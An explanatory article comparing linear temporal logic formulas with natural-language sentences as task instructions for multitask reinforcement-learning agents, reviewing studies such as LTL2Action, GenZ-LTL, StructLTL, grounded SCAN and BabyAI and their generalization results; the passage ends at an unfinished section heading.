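# Formal formulas and natural language as ways of giving tasks to multitask agents

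## What does it mean to give an agent a task as a formula or as a sentence?

A multitask agent is a robot or software program that has learned to do many different things and needs an instruction to specify which one its user wants now. The instruction may be an ordinary sentence, such as "bring coffee to the office and never enter the lab", a short computer program, or a formula in a formal language, which has a fixed grammar and a mathematical definition of what each expression means. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward when things go well, and shift towards the actions that earn more reward.

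Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, write that researchers have long studied instructions in natural language and that interest in formal ones has grown more recently. They say that with a formal language, a computer can construct rewards automatically, the syntax shows the structure of the task, and the meaning is well defined. Whether these advantages help an agent with tasks it has never practised depends on how the instruction affects the agent's choice of action.

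### One policy for many tasks

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a single task, researchers write it as π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a when it observes state s. Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with a coffee machine to its left and a mail room to its right. It should go left if its task is to fetch coffee and right if its task is to fetch the mail. The observation is the same in both cases, so a policy with no other input must return the same probabilities for both, and it will often fail at one of them. A task-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, task), also takes a description of the task as input, so it can choose different actions for the two tasks.

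The alternative is to learn a separate policy for each task. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) took a similar approach in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*. Their algorithm learned a separate set of action values for every task on a fixed list and for every subtask it could extract from the list. Given the two tasks "reach b, then c" and "reach d, then c", it learned three sets of values, because both tasks leave "reach c" as a remainder. Sharing the values for "reach c" reduces training, but the agent has no learned values to use when a task and its remainders are missing from the list. Lists also become unmanageable when there are many tasks, and Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) worked with sets of up to 10³⁹ distinct tasks in *LTL2Action*. A single network that reads a description can at least attempt a task that wasn't in its training, since the new description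 consists of pieces that were.

Jackermeier and colleagues write the aim of training as

π* ∈ arg max over π of E[ 1(τ ⊨ φ) ], with φ drawn from D and τ produced by π given φ.

Here φ is a task, D is a probability distribution over tasks, and τ is the trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that results when the policy acts on φ. The expression 1(τ ⊨ φ) equals 1 if the trajectory fulfils the task and 0 otherwise. The best policy therefore has the highest average success rate over tasks drawn from D.

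### The coffee task in linear temporal logic

The formal language in most of this work is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first developed for verifying systems that run continuously and react to their surroundings. Its building blocks are propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step. For the coffee task three are enough: *coffee* (the agent has coffee), *office* (the agent is at the office) and *lab* (the agent is in the lab). The whole grammar fits on one line:

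φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

The constant "true" and every proposition p are formulas, and the operators "not", "and", "next" and "until" build new formulas from existing formulas φ and ψ. "Or", "eventually" and "always" are shorthand: φ ∨ ψ stands for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), F φ for ⊤ U φ, and G φ for ¬F ¬φ. Some papers use a circle, a diamond and a square instead of X, F and G.

A formula is true or false of a trace, which is an infinite sequence σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … where each σᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i.

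| Formula | Reading | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| p | proposition | p is in σᵢ |
| ¬φ | not | φ is false at step i |
| φ ∧ ψ | and | φ and ψ are both true at step i |
| X φ | next | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step j, now or later, and φ is true at every step from i up to j, not counting j |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some step, now or later |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every step from i on |

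The coffee task becomes

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G(¬lab).

In the formula F(coffee ∧ F office), the inner part, coffee ∧ F office, holds at a moment when the agent has coffee and will be at the office then or later. The outer F requires such a moment to come. The nesting fixes the order, whereas F coffee ∧ F office would also accept an agent that visited the office first and fetched the coffee afterwards. The formula settles some questions that the sentence leaves open, but not always as a person would wish. For example, it accepts an agent that spills the coffee on the way to the office.

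The example is adapted from *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018). Their agent moved through a small grid of rooms and had to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. They wrote the task as a reward machine, a diagram with a handful of states. The machine stays in its starting state until the agent picks up coffee, then stays in another until the agent reaches the office, when it gives a reward of 1. If the agent steps on a decoration, the machine moves to a dead end from which it can give no reward. The same diagram describes the example's coffee task if the lab replaces the decorations.

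### Event detectors and progression

Applying a formula about coffee and offices to a camera image requires an event detector, or labelling function, to decide which propositions are true. This function, written L, maps each state s to the set of propositions true in s, so L(s) = {coffee} when the agent is in the corridor with a cup in its hand. Toro Icarte and colleagues compare it to the object detectors of computer vision. In their account, it also lets people write tasks knowing only the vocabulary of propositions, not how the agent represents the world internally.

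Jackermeier and colleagues assume that the detector is known, as do most studies in this line. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, call this assumption unrealistic for an agent with only raw sensors, and train a detector alongside the policy. The assumption affects any comparison between formulas and sentences, because an agent given a perfect detector does not have to learn grounding, the link between a symbol and what it stands for in the agent's observations, while an agent that reads sentences usually does.

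With the detector in place, the agent can keep its formula up to date. Progression rewrites the formula after each step so that it states only what remains to be done. The rules go back to Bacchus and Kabanza in the 1990s, and there is one for each line of the grammar:

- prog(σ, p) is true if p is in σ, and false otherwise
- prog(σ, ¬φ) = ¬prog(σ, φ)
- prog(σ, φ ∧ ψ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ)
- prog(σ, X φ) = φ
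- prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

The rule for "until" yields two rules that are more convenient for the coffee task: prog(σ, F φ) = prog(σ, φ) ∨ F φ, and prog(σ, G φ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ G φ.

Take the step at which the agent picks up the coffee, where the detector returns {coffee}. The proposition *coffee* progresses to true. F office progresses to "false or F office", which is just F office. The first half of the task therefore becomes F office ∨ F(coffee ∧ F office). Any future that makes the right-hand side true also makes F office true, so the expression shrinks to F office. In the other half, ¬lab progresses to true and G(¬lab) stays as it was. What remains is F office ∧ G(¬lab). A full run looks like this:

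| Step | Where the agent is | Detector output | Formula after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | corridor | nothing | F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G(¬lab) |
| 1 | coffee machine | {coffee} | F office ∧ G(¬lab) |
| 2 | corridor | {coffee} | F office ∧ G(¬lab) |
| 3 | office | {coffee, office} | G(¬lab) |

Had the agent cut through the lab at step 2, ¬lab would have progressed to false and the whole formula with it.

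Progression gives the agent a memory. If the agent observes only its position, steps 0 and 2 look the same but require opposite moves. The progressed formula differs between the two steps, so the agent can distinguish them. Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that when progression updates the instruction, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the current formula.

In the last row of the table, G(¬lab) remains after the delivery and never becomes true, because only an endless run without a visit to the lab could confirm it. An agent that earns its reward when the formula becomes true would therefore never receive it. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this by using only co-safe formulas, whose truth can be confirmed in a finite number of steps, and by replacing "never q" with "not q until p". The co-safe version of the coffee task is ¬lab U (coffee ∧ (¬lab U office)), which becomes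 true when the agent reaches the office with the coffee. This changes the task's meaning, since the agent may now enter the lab after the delivery. Pannacci and colleagues use a task of the same form, in which the agent must collect objects in order without touching lava.

### The same task as a sentence

An agent usually processes a sentence more directly. Software splits "bring coffee to the office and never enter the lab" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. A neural network combines these into a single vector for the whole sentence. Another network turns the observation into a vector, and the policy uses both vectors to compute a probability for each action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) calls this a common approach since the arrival of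 deep learning. Earlier systems more often parsed the sentence into a formal language first.

The simplest form of this design has no event detector, and nothing removes completed parts of the task. The sentence stays the same after the agent picks up the coffee, so the agent has to work out from its observations, or from a memory inside the network, that only the office is left. It must also learn from reward or demonstrations what "coffee" looks like and that "never" applies to the whole run.

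Neural networks can encode formulas as well as sentences. Vaezipoor and colleagues tried encoding an LTL formula as a string of tokens, like a sentence, and as a tree that follows its grammar. The main difference between the two ways of giving a task is that a formula comes with a detector and exact rewriting rules outside the network, while a sentence relies on whatever the network has learned about words.

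An agent can be given an instruction and not use it. In *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022) studied GATA, then a leading agent for text-only games, on cooking tasks whose goal appears in a cookbook. The trained agent opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games, and training it without the instructions hardly changed its scores. Such an agent receives a task description among its inputs but behaves almost as if its policy were π(a | s), which depends only on the state.

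### Programs

Programs are another kind of formal description, closer to a recipe than to a statement of what must be true. A program for the first half of the coffee task might read:

```
while not holding(coffee):
    go_to(coffee_machine)
    if cup_ready():
        take(coffee)
go_to(office)
```

Running the program requires an interpreter, which is hand-written code that steps through the program and passes the agent one subtask at a time. It also requires a way to check the conditions after "while" and "if". Sun, Wu and Lim (2020), in *Program Guided Agent*, built such a system for a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. Their framework detects the agent's circumstances and directs a multitask policy to the matching subtask. They chose programs because sentences "can sometimes be ambiguous even to humans". The learned policy doesn't have to process "while" or "if", because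 the interpreter handles them. The program above has no separate line for the ban on the lab, so every movement command would have to comply with it.

### Why researchers turned to formal instructions

Formulas appealed to researchers for their precision, but also in large part because they make it easier to supply the reward that reinforcement learning needs for every task. Vaezipoor and colleagues considered it infeasible for people to write a reward function for every possible task, and thought it unclear what reward an agent should optimize when the task is given as a sentence. An ordinary sentence comes with no exact rule for deciding whether a run has fulfilled it, so researchers have to program that check separately or, as in some of the work that Luketina and colleagues survey, train a model to supply the reward. With LTL, a computer can generate random formulas from the grammar and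 use the event detector to check whether each run fulfilled its formula, with no human labels.

Sentences can share part of this advantage. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) is a training platform with 19 levels of increasing difficulty, whose instructions come from an artificial language that is a strict subset of English. Luketina and colleagues found that most work on language in reinforcement learning used similar synthetic text, generated from a simple grammar and a small vocabulary, partly because such data was easy to acquire. Many "natural language" results from those years therefore concern sentences that are nearly as regular as formulas. Toro Icarte and colleagues, who advocated LTL, made no strong claim about how easily a lay person could write it.

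### Kinds of novelty, and what success on them would show

"A task the agent was never trained on" covers several situations, some much harder than others. Suppose an agent has trained on two tasks, bringing coffee to the office and bringing mail to the desk, using the formulas F(coffee ∧ F office) and F(mail ∧ F desk) and the matching sentences.

| What is new | Test formula | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
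| The combination | F(mail ∧ F office) | "bring the mail to the office" |
| The length | F(coffee ∧ F(office ∧ F(mail ∧ F desk))) | "bring coffee to the office, then take the mail to the desk" |
| A symbol or word | F(tea ∧ F office) | "bring tea to the office" |
| The phrasing | ⊤ U (coffee ∧ F office) | "the office could do with a coffee" |

Sentences have the advantage in the third row, at least in principle. LTL methods usually learn a separate vector for each proposition, so the vector for a new proposition such as *tea* is untrained. The word "tea" may already have a vector, learned from large amounts of text, that is close to the one for "coffee". Luketina and colleagues give the example of a text classifier trained on "spider" but not "scorpion" that can still classify a document about scorpions as one about arachnids. A milder case is a familiar kind of proposition with a new number.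 In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) let propositions carry numbers, such as the position to which a robot arm should move an object, and distinguish generalization to new numbers from generalization to new formula structures.

New phrasing is mostly a problem for tasks given as sentences, because people can ask for the same thing, such as coffee, in many different ways. Formulas have a smaller version of this problem. For example, F φ and ⊤ U φ mean the same thing, but they are different inputs to a network that processes a formula's grammar.

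Systematic generalization is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that appeared separately in training. It differs from predictability, which means that a person can know in advance which tasks the agent will complete. An agent that succeeds at nine in ten new combinations generalizes well, but if its failures follow no pattern anyone can find, its user cannot tell whether the next instruction will work. Another agent might complete every two-step task and fail at every three-step one. It generalizes only to short tasks, but anyone who knows this limit can predict when it will fail.

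A formula defines exactly which trajectories count as success before the run begins, but it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will produce one of them. A high average score doesn't guarantee success on a particular task either. If tasks containing G(¬lab) make up a tenth of the distribution, an agent that fails all of them and succeeds at the rest still scores 0.9 on the objective that Jackermeier and colleagues give.

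## Do agents trained on formulas carry out formulas they have never seen?

Agents trained on formulas carry out many formulas they have never seen. In the latest studies, the best agents succeed in more than 90% of runs on most test formulas, although they act in small simulated worlds and receive a perfect event detector. Earlier results were more uneven and depended heavily on the design of the neural network and on the code that prepares the formula for it.

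### "Not" and "or" after training on six objects

León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked how few examples an agent needs before it can apply "not" and "or" to new objects. Their agents had to reach objects on grid maps. An instruction could be to reach a named object, something other than a named object, or either of two objects. Longer instructions chained these pieces together, but hand-written code split the chain, so the network received only one piece at a time.

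The smallest training set contained six objects. In a map inspired by Minecraft, the instruction was a picture of the object, and the test used objects absent from training. In a second environment, MiniGrid, the agents learned the names of all objects from plain "reach this" instructions but saw "not" and "or" only with the training objects.

An agent can score well on such maps without following its instruction, by walking quickly to every object. To detect this, León and colleagues built maps with two objects, one that gave a reward and one that gave a penalty. Instructions were either reliable, pointing to the rewarding object, or deceptive, pointing to the penalized one. Training instructions had always been reliable, so an agent that follows instructions should score much worse when they are deceptive, while an agent that ignores them should score the same. They looked for a ratio of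 roughly two to one between scores with reliable and deceptive instructions.

The table gives their results for "not" after training on six objects. An agent moving at random would score 1.

| Environment | Vision network | Reliable | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft-like | Atari-CNN (not aligned) | 3.82 | 3.81 |
| Minecraft-like | ResNet (weakly aligned) | 3.52 | 3.49 |
| Minecraft-like | Env-CNN (strongly aligned) | 2.20 | 0.44 |
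| MiniGrid | ResNet (not aligned) | 3.02 | 2.97 |
| MiniGrid | Atari-CNN (weakly aligned) | 2.83 | 0.44 |
| MiniGrid | Env-CNN (strongly aligned) | 2.01 | 0.41 |

Within each environment, the agents differed only in the network layers that slide small filters across the image. In a weakly aligned network, the filters' size and step length divide evenly into the size of a map tile. A strongly aligned network also produces exactly one output position per tile. Only the strongly aligned design passed in both environments. It largely passed even when its filters kept their random starting values, which suggests that the layout mattered more than what the filters had learned. León and colleagues did not claim to explain why.

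On ordinary test maps in the Minecraft-like world, the unaligned network scored 2.87 and the strongly aligned one 1.8, so the agent that ignored its instructions would have looked better on average reward alone. Training with more objects helped in some cases. With 20 objects, the unaligned network in MiniGrid scored 5.05 on reliable instructions and 0.20 on deceptive ones, but the unaligned network in the Minecraft-like world still did not distinguish between them.

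The same group then looked for a network design that would generalize better. *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2021) splits the network into two streams. One represents the surroundings without access to the instruction, and the other combines the instruction and the observation into a compact summary of the current goal. They report better generalization with this design, on instructions such as "avoid grass until you reach an axe or a sword". However, they were lenient about the "avoid" part, because they judged each run from the step after the last violation. An agent that stepped on grass and later reached the axe could still count as having satisfied the task, and the violation only lowered its reward.

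### Longer and wider formulas

León and colleagues used code to simplify long instructions before the network saw them. Vaezipoor and colleagues instead gave the network the whole remaining formula, which progression shortened after each step. Their main test world, LetterWorld, is a grid of 49 squares with 12 letters, each appearing twice. One task generator produced the set of some 10³⁹ tasks, each made of letter sequences to complete in parallel, such as "C, then A, then B" together with "D, then A". A second generator added letters to avoid and could produce more than 970 million tasks.

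With so many possibilities, nearly every test formula is new but has the same form as the training formulas. Vaezipoor and colleagues therefore also tested formulas larger than any in training. For the parallel sequences, they raised the maximum depth from 5 to 15 and the maximum number of sequences from 4 to 12. For the avoidance tasks, they raised depth from 3 to 6 and the number of parallel parts from 2 to 3. The longest formulas grew from 75 symbols to 210.

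They compared two main ways of encoding a formula. A graph network passes information up the formula's tree, from the propositions to the top operator. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) processes the symbols one after another. The "myopic" agent in the table receives only information about which propositions would advance the task now and which would ruin it. Each run scores 1 if the agent fulfils the formula, −1 if the agent breaks it and 0 if time runs out.

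| Agent | Avoidance: training sizes | Deeper | More parts | Sequences: training sizes | Deeper | More parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, pretrained, with progression | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Graph network with progression | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GRU with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| GRU without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
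| Myopic | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The graph network performed far better than the GRU on deeper formulas, but the GRU ran two to three times faster. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), another design that reads symbols in order, also had lower learning curves than the graph network on formulas of training size.

Progression made at least as much difference as the encoder. Without it, the GRU's score on deeper sequences was close to zero. One likely reason is that progression eventually reduces a long formula to a size the network was trained on. Avoidance tasks with three parallel parts remained difficult for every agent. A score of 0.64 could mean that 64% of runs succeeded and the rest timed out, or that 82% succeeded and 18% violated the formula. The difference matters a lot to a user who cares about the ban.

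The figure of 10³⁹ also overstates the variety, because all of those formulas share one template. When later researchers tested LTL2Action on formulas with other structures, its success rate was much lower.

### From formulas to subgoals

Recent methods convert the formula into a Büchi automaton before the agent acts. The automaton is a diagram whose states record progress on the task and whose arrows are labelled with conditions on the propositions. A run fulfils the formula if it can pass through certain accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton can also represent endless tasks, such as patrolling two rooms forever. A search through the diagram finds paths that fulfil the formula, and each step on a path gives a subgoal with something to reach and things to avoid on the way.

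Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, train an agent, GenZ-LTL, on single subgoals drawn at random. Training treats "avoid" as a hard constraint rather than a penalty to trade off against speed. The method also simplifies what the agent observes. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot moves between coloured zones and has a separate distance sensor for each colour. If the subgoal is to reach green and avoid blue and red, the method gives the policy the green sensor's reading as "reach" and merges the blue and red readings as "avoid". The policy's input doesn't identify the colours, so a new combination of colours produces the same kind of input as a familiar one. Part of the generalization therefore comes from the hand-designed sensor processing.

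Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with four other methods that take formulas: LTL2Action; GCRL-LTL, which chooses a path by a rule of thumb; DeepLTL, which gives the policy the whole sequence of subgoals; and RAD-embeddings, which learns vectors for entire automata. Each row of the table shows success rates averaged over four formulas. Each method had five training runs, each with a different random starting value (seed), and 100 attempts per seed at each formula.

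| Test formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, from earlier work | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| LetterWorld, more complex | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| ZoneEnv, from earlier work | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| ZoneEnv, more complex | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

GenZ-LTL broke the formula in at most about 1% of runs. Its success rate also stayed high on chains of up to 12 subgoals, while those of DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL fell quickly. This is expected from its design, because the policy handles the twelfth subgoal exactly as it handles the first. On endless tasks in ZoneEnv, it entered a forbidden zone in 3% to 7% of runs, compared with 13% to 39% for DeepLTL. These two comparisons cover 16 finite and 6 endless formulas, all possible to fulfil, although the paper's title includes the word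 "arbitrary" to describe the requirements.

### Planning ahead and combining conditions

Working on one subgoal at a time can fail when the first subgoal affects whether the agent can reach the second. Jackermeier and colleagues built a version of ZoneEnv in which all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. The task F purple ∧ F green allows either order, but the robot can complete it only by visiting green first. GenZ-LTL, which pursues one subgoal at a time, succeeded in 51% of runs on this task and 13% on a longer formula with the same problem. Their method, StructLTL, gives the policy the full sequence of subgoals so it can take later ones into account while pursuing the current one. It succeeded in 95% and 81% of runs, respectively.

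StructLTL also changes how the policy receives each subgoal. DeepLTL lists every set of propositions that would satisfy the subgoal and learns a separate vector for each set. StructLTL computes the shortest formula that covers all these sets, such as "a and not c", and builds the formula's vector from vectors for a and c. Jackermeier and colleagues tested this in a simulated warehouse where an agent carries crates and vases between regions, so several propositions are often true at once. They trained the agents on conditions with at most two parts joined by "and", then tested them on conditions with three, such as carrying a crate and a vase while standing in region A.

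| Success rate on six tasks with three joined conditions | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| GenZ-LTL without its sensor processing | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| StructLTL | 0.77 | 0.97 |

GenZ-LTL ran without its sensor processing because the warehouse sensors lack the uniform structure this processing needs. In the last three tasks, the agent also had to put both objects down in the right place, and DeepLTL succeeded in only 4% to 12% of runs. StructLTL trained on sequences of at most two subgoals but kept high success rates on randomly generated chains of up to 12. On one warehouse task, though, it succeeded in 80% of runs, below DeepLTL at 88% and GenZ-LTL at 93%.

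These experiments also complicate the earlier finding in favour of graph networks. In a 2025 version of the method, Jackermeier and colleagues used a graph network to encode each condition and tested it in ChessWorld, where a white king must reach squares attacked by certain black pieces and avoid squares attacked by others. This version succeeded in 74% to 99% of runs across seven sets of finite tasks and beat DeepLTL on six. In the warehouse, however, a graph network learned quickly at first and then became unstable. An encoder designed for the shape of these short formulas did better than both the graph network and a GRU.

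### Training on formal goals at a larger scale

XLand is the largest case of agents trained on formally stated goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team, 2021) describes it as a family of simulated three-dimensional worlds with movable objects and, in many games, other players. A goal uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine simple statements about the current state, such as one object being near another. The agent receives the goal as an input and earns reward for each step when the goal is true.

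The team tested agents on games kept out of training, including forms of hide and seek and capture the flag, and the agents earned reward in many of them without further training. These games vary more than tasks built from coloured zones or letters. But XLand's goals contain no "until" or "eventually", so they don't test whether an agent can follow a nested order of events. Earning some reward is also a weaker standard than fulfilling a formula.

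### Do agents treat equivalent formulas alike?

If a formula's meaning predicts what an agent does, the agent should behave the same way when given two formulas with the same meaning. None of the main experiments in these studies compares an agent's behaviour on two equivalent formulas, so the evidence is indirect.

In one test by León and colleagues, the instruction offered a choice of two objects, but only the second was on the map. The unaligned network in MiniGrid, trained on 20 objects, had followed "or" fairly well when both objects were present, scoring 5.03 with reliable instructions and 1.75 with deceptive ones. With only the second present, the scores were 2.60 and 2.37, so the network seems to have made little use of the second name. It would probably behave differently if the names were swapped, although "A or B" and "B or A" mean the same. The strongly aligned network did respond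 to the second name, with scores of 1.81 and 0.50.

Later designs remove some of this sensitivity. In LTL2Action, the graph network uses different connections for the left and right sides of every two-part operator, so it would have to learn that order makes no difference to "and". Vaezipoor and colleagues reduce the problem by running a program that simplifies the formula after each step. StructLTL goes further by adding up the vectors of the propositions in a condition, which gives the same result in any order. It also computes the policy's input for each short formula from the set of situations that satisfy it, so two equivalent conditions on an arrow of the automaton give identical input, whatever the policy has learned.

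That guarantee covers only single conditions. Two equivalent temporal formulas can still produce automata with different shapes, so the policy may receive different sequences of subgoals.

### Failures on well-formed formulas

GenZ-LTL pursues one subgoal at a time, so it is likely to have trouble when an early choice closes off a later one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. When the agent has tried all the subgoals open to it, it reports failure, even though a different earlier choice might have fulfilled the formula. It cannot tell in advance whether a task is possible unless it has a full model of its surroundings.

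Difficulty also rises gradually with features that the formula specifies. In ChessWorld, every method's success rate fell as the number of pieces to avoid rose from one to five. But features that the formula leaves out affect difficulty too. When Guo and colleagues made the zones in ZoneEnv larger or more numerous, all methods did worse on their test tasks.

Other failures depend on chance during training. On one set of endless tasks in ChessWorld, the method of Jackermeier and colleagues had an average success rate of 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 36.7 points over five seeds. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, a spread this large means at least one of the five agents failed more than half the time. The agents had the same design and training programme, so a user could have identified a bad one only by testing it, not by reading the formula.

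### The missing comparison with sentences

All of these experiments compare agents that take formulas with each other or with agents that get no instruction. They show that formula-trained agents can generalize, and which designs help. They cannot show that logic works better than language, because none includes an agent that receives the same tasks as sentences.

León and colleagues come closest, by comparing their results with an earlier study of English instructions by Hill and colleagues. That study suggested that an agent needs about 100 training instructions to generalize "not", while León and colleagues' agent needed six. Using logic instead of English is only one possible cause of this difference. Hill and colleagues used a ResNet, which did barely better than chance after training on 40 negated instructions. León and colleagues found that a ResNet could generalize "not" after 20,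 and they attributed this to choosing the version of each agent that did best on a separate set of objects. This change in training procedure made a large difference without any change from English to logic.

Formula-trained agents also benefit from the detector and the code that tracks the task, and sentence-trained agents usually have neither. In the LTL2Action experiments, the GRU without progression still read formulas, but it failed on almost all the deeper ones. An agent that read sentences might improve just as much if it had a detector and a running record of what remained to be done.

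## Do agents trained on sentences carry out sentences they have never seen?

Agents trained on sentences carry out some kinds of new sentences almost perfectly but almost always fail at others. They often succeed when a new instruction pairs a familiar verb with a familiar object, but do much worse with "not" or with an adverb they have rarely seen. Robot models built on large pretrained models can complete many tasks without using the instruction, so a high success rate on reworded instructions does not show that they understood the new wording.

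### New pairings and "not" in a simulated room

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent from scratch to follow short instructions, such as "lift a pencil", in a simulated room that it saw in first person. During training, the agent practised finding every object in a set but lifting only some of them. When told to lift the others, it did so with near-perfect accuracy. In another test, it practised lifting every object but putting only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place more than 90% of the time.

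Negation was harder. Each room contained two objects, so an agent told to find something that is not a box had to go to the other object, and guessing would succeed half the time. The agent practised "find" with every object but "find not" with only some of them. It followed 40% of new negated instructions after practice with 6 negated words, 60% after 40 words and 78% after 100. The 40% score is worse than guessing because the agent tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other training objects, rather than as a rule it could apply to new ones.

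The environment also affected agents' success with the same instructions. Hill and colleagues set the task of putting objects on a bed in both the simulated room and a flat grid world viewed from above. Agents practised with three objects and were then tested on seven others. They succeeded 63% of the time in the room and 40% in the grid world. Success in the grid world rose to 60% when the view moved with the agent, so most of the difference came from the viewpoint.

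They then tested whether language caused the generalization. In a new grid-world task, the agent had to collect four objects of one colour and shape and leave four objects of another kind alone. One agent received the name of the kind to collect. The other received no words and had to guess with its first pick, so the comparison counted only episodes in which the first pick was correct. Both agents trained on half of the possible combinations of colour and shape.

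On the other half, both agents did substantially better than chance. The agent without language scored somewhat lower, but its training score was lower by a similar amount, and the difference became negligible as training continued. Hill and colleagues do not consider this conclusive, but it suggests that an agent can generalize to new combinations because of how it perceives objects. If so, replacing a sentence with a formula might change little.

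### The tests in grounded SCAN

In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) introduced grounded SCAN, a benchmark designed to test several kinds of new sentence separately. A neural network receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and a symbolic description of a small grid. It must output the full sequence of moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure. The network learns from demonstrations rather than from reward, and the main training set contains more than 300,000 of them.

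Each test leaves one kind of example out of training. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for a standard network with and without GECA, which creates extra training examples by swapping phrases that appear in similar contexts.

| Test | What training leaves out | Standard | With GECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing systematic | 97.7 | 87.6 |
| Yellow squares | Commands that call a target square "yellow" | 55.0 | 34.9 |
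| Red squares | Red squares as targets | 23.5 | 78.8 |
| Direction | Targets to the south-west | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Small" | Size-2 circles as the "small" circle | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| Heavy objects | Pushing squares of size 3 | 92.5 | 86.0 |
| "Cautiously" | All but one example of the word | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Verb and adverb | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7 | 11.8 |
| Length | Sequences of more than 15 moves | 2.1 | not tested |

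Both versions succeeded at the test with heavy objects, which need two pushes or two pulls to move one grid cell. The networks had learned this from pulling squares of size 3 and applied it to pushing them. GECA helped with red squares, as its design suggests, but not with the other kinds of novelty.

The score for yellow squares varied widely between training runs. Its standard deviation over three runs was 39 points, even though the runs used the same design and the same set of examples. Some formula-trained agents varied about as much.

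Some of these failures have little to do with language, so a formula that named the same target would not remove them. When the target was to the south-west, the network attended to the correct square but usually walked all the way west or south and failed to turn. In the length test, every command had appeared in training and only the routes were longer.

The tests of "small" and "cautiously" do concern meaning. When a command gave the circle's colour as well as its size, the standard network was right 53% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen at random between the two circles of that colour. Even 50 examples of "cautiously", which requires looking both ways before each step, raised its score only to 4.6%. Both versions learned their words only from these demonstrations, so their failures do not show that networks with other designs or training would also fail.

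### New combinations in BabyAI

A change of network design can make a large difference. *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (Hashemi Dijujin, Razavi Rohani and colleagues, 2025) used six levels of BabyAI, the platform whose instructions come from a small subset of English. In four levels, the training instructions left out six pairs of colour and object, such as "red box" and "green ball". In a level about opening doors in a given order, they left out six ordered pairs, such as the blue door and then the yellow one. The remaining level mixed several kinds of instruction, some of which were also left out of training.

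They compared five designs, with two training runs each. Their own design, ICMO, applies a set of learned rules to individual parts of the observation and brings in the sentence later, in the agent's memory. FiLM uses the sentence early, to adjust how the network processes the observation. AttentionFusion weighs the words against parts of the observation. CNN-GRU processes the observation and the sentence separately and joins them near the end. The "raw" design sends the observation straight to memory.

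| Design | Test success, all six levels | New objects with several verbs | New door orders | Training reward minus test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| CNN-GRU | 0.74 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| FiLM | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| AttentionFusion | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| ICMO | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

ICMO did almost as well on new instructions as on those from training. This fits León and colleagues' earlier finding that formula-trained agents generalize better when part of the network represents the surroundings without the instruction. FiLM's score is harder to interpret because on some levels it had also learned little during training.

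The result for door orders is less impressive than it looks, because agents may have practised the reserved orders in a different wording. BabyAI can also express an order with "after", as in "open the yellow door after you open the blue door", but the list of reserved phrases contains only the wording with "then". The agents also received symbolic codes for each object's type and colour instead of camera images, which makes grounding much easier.

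### Agents that start with a knowledge of words

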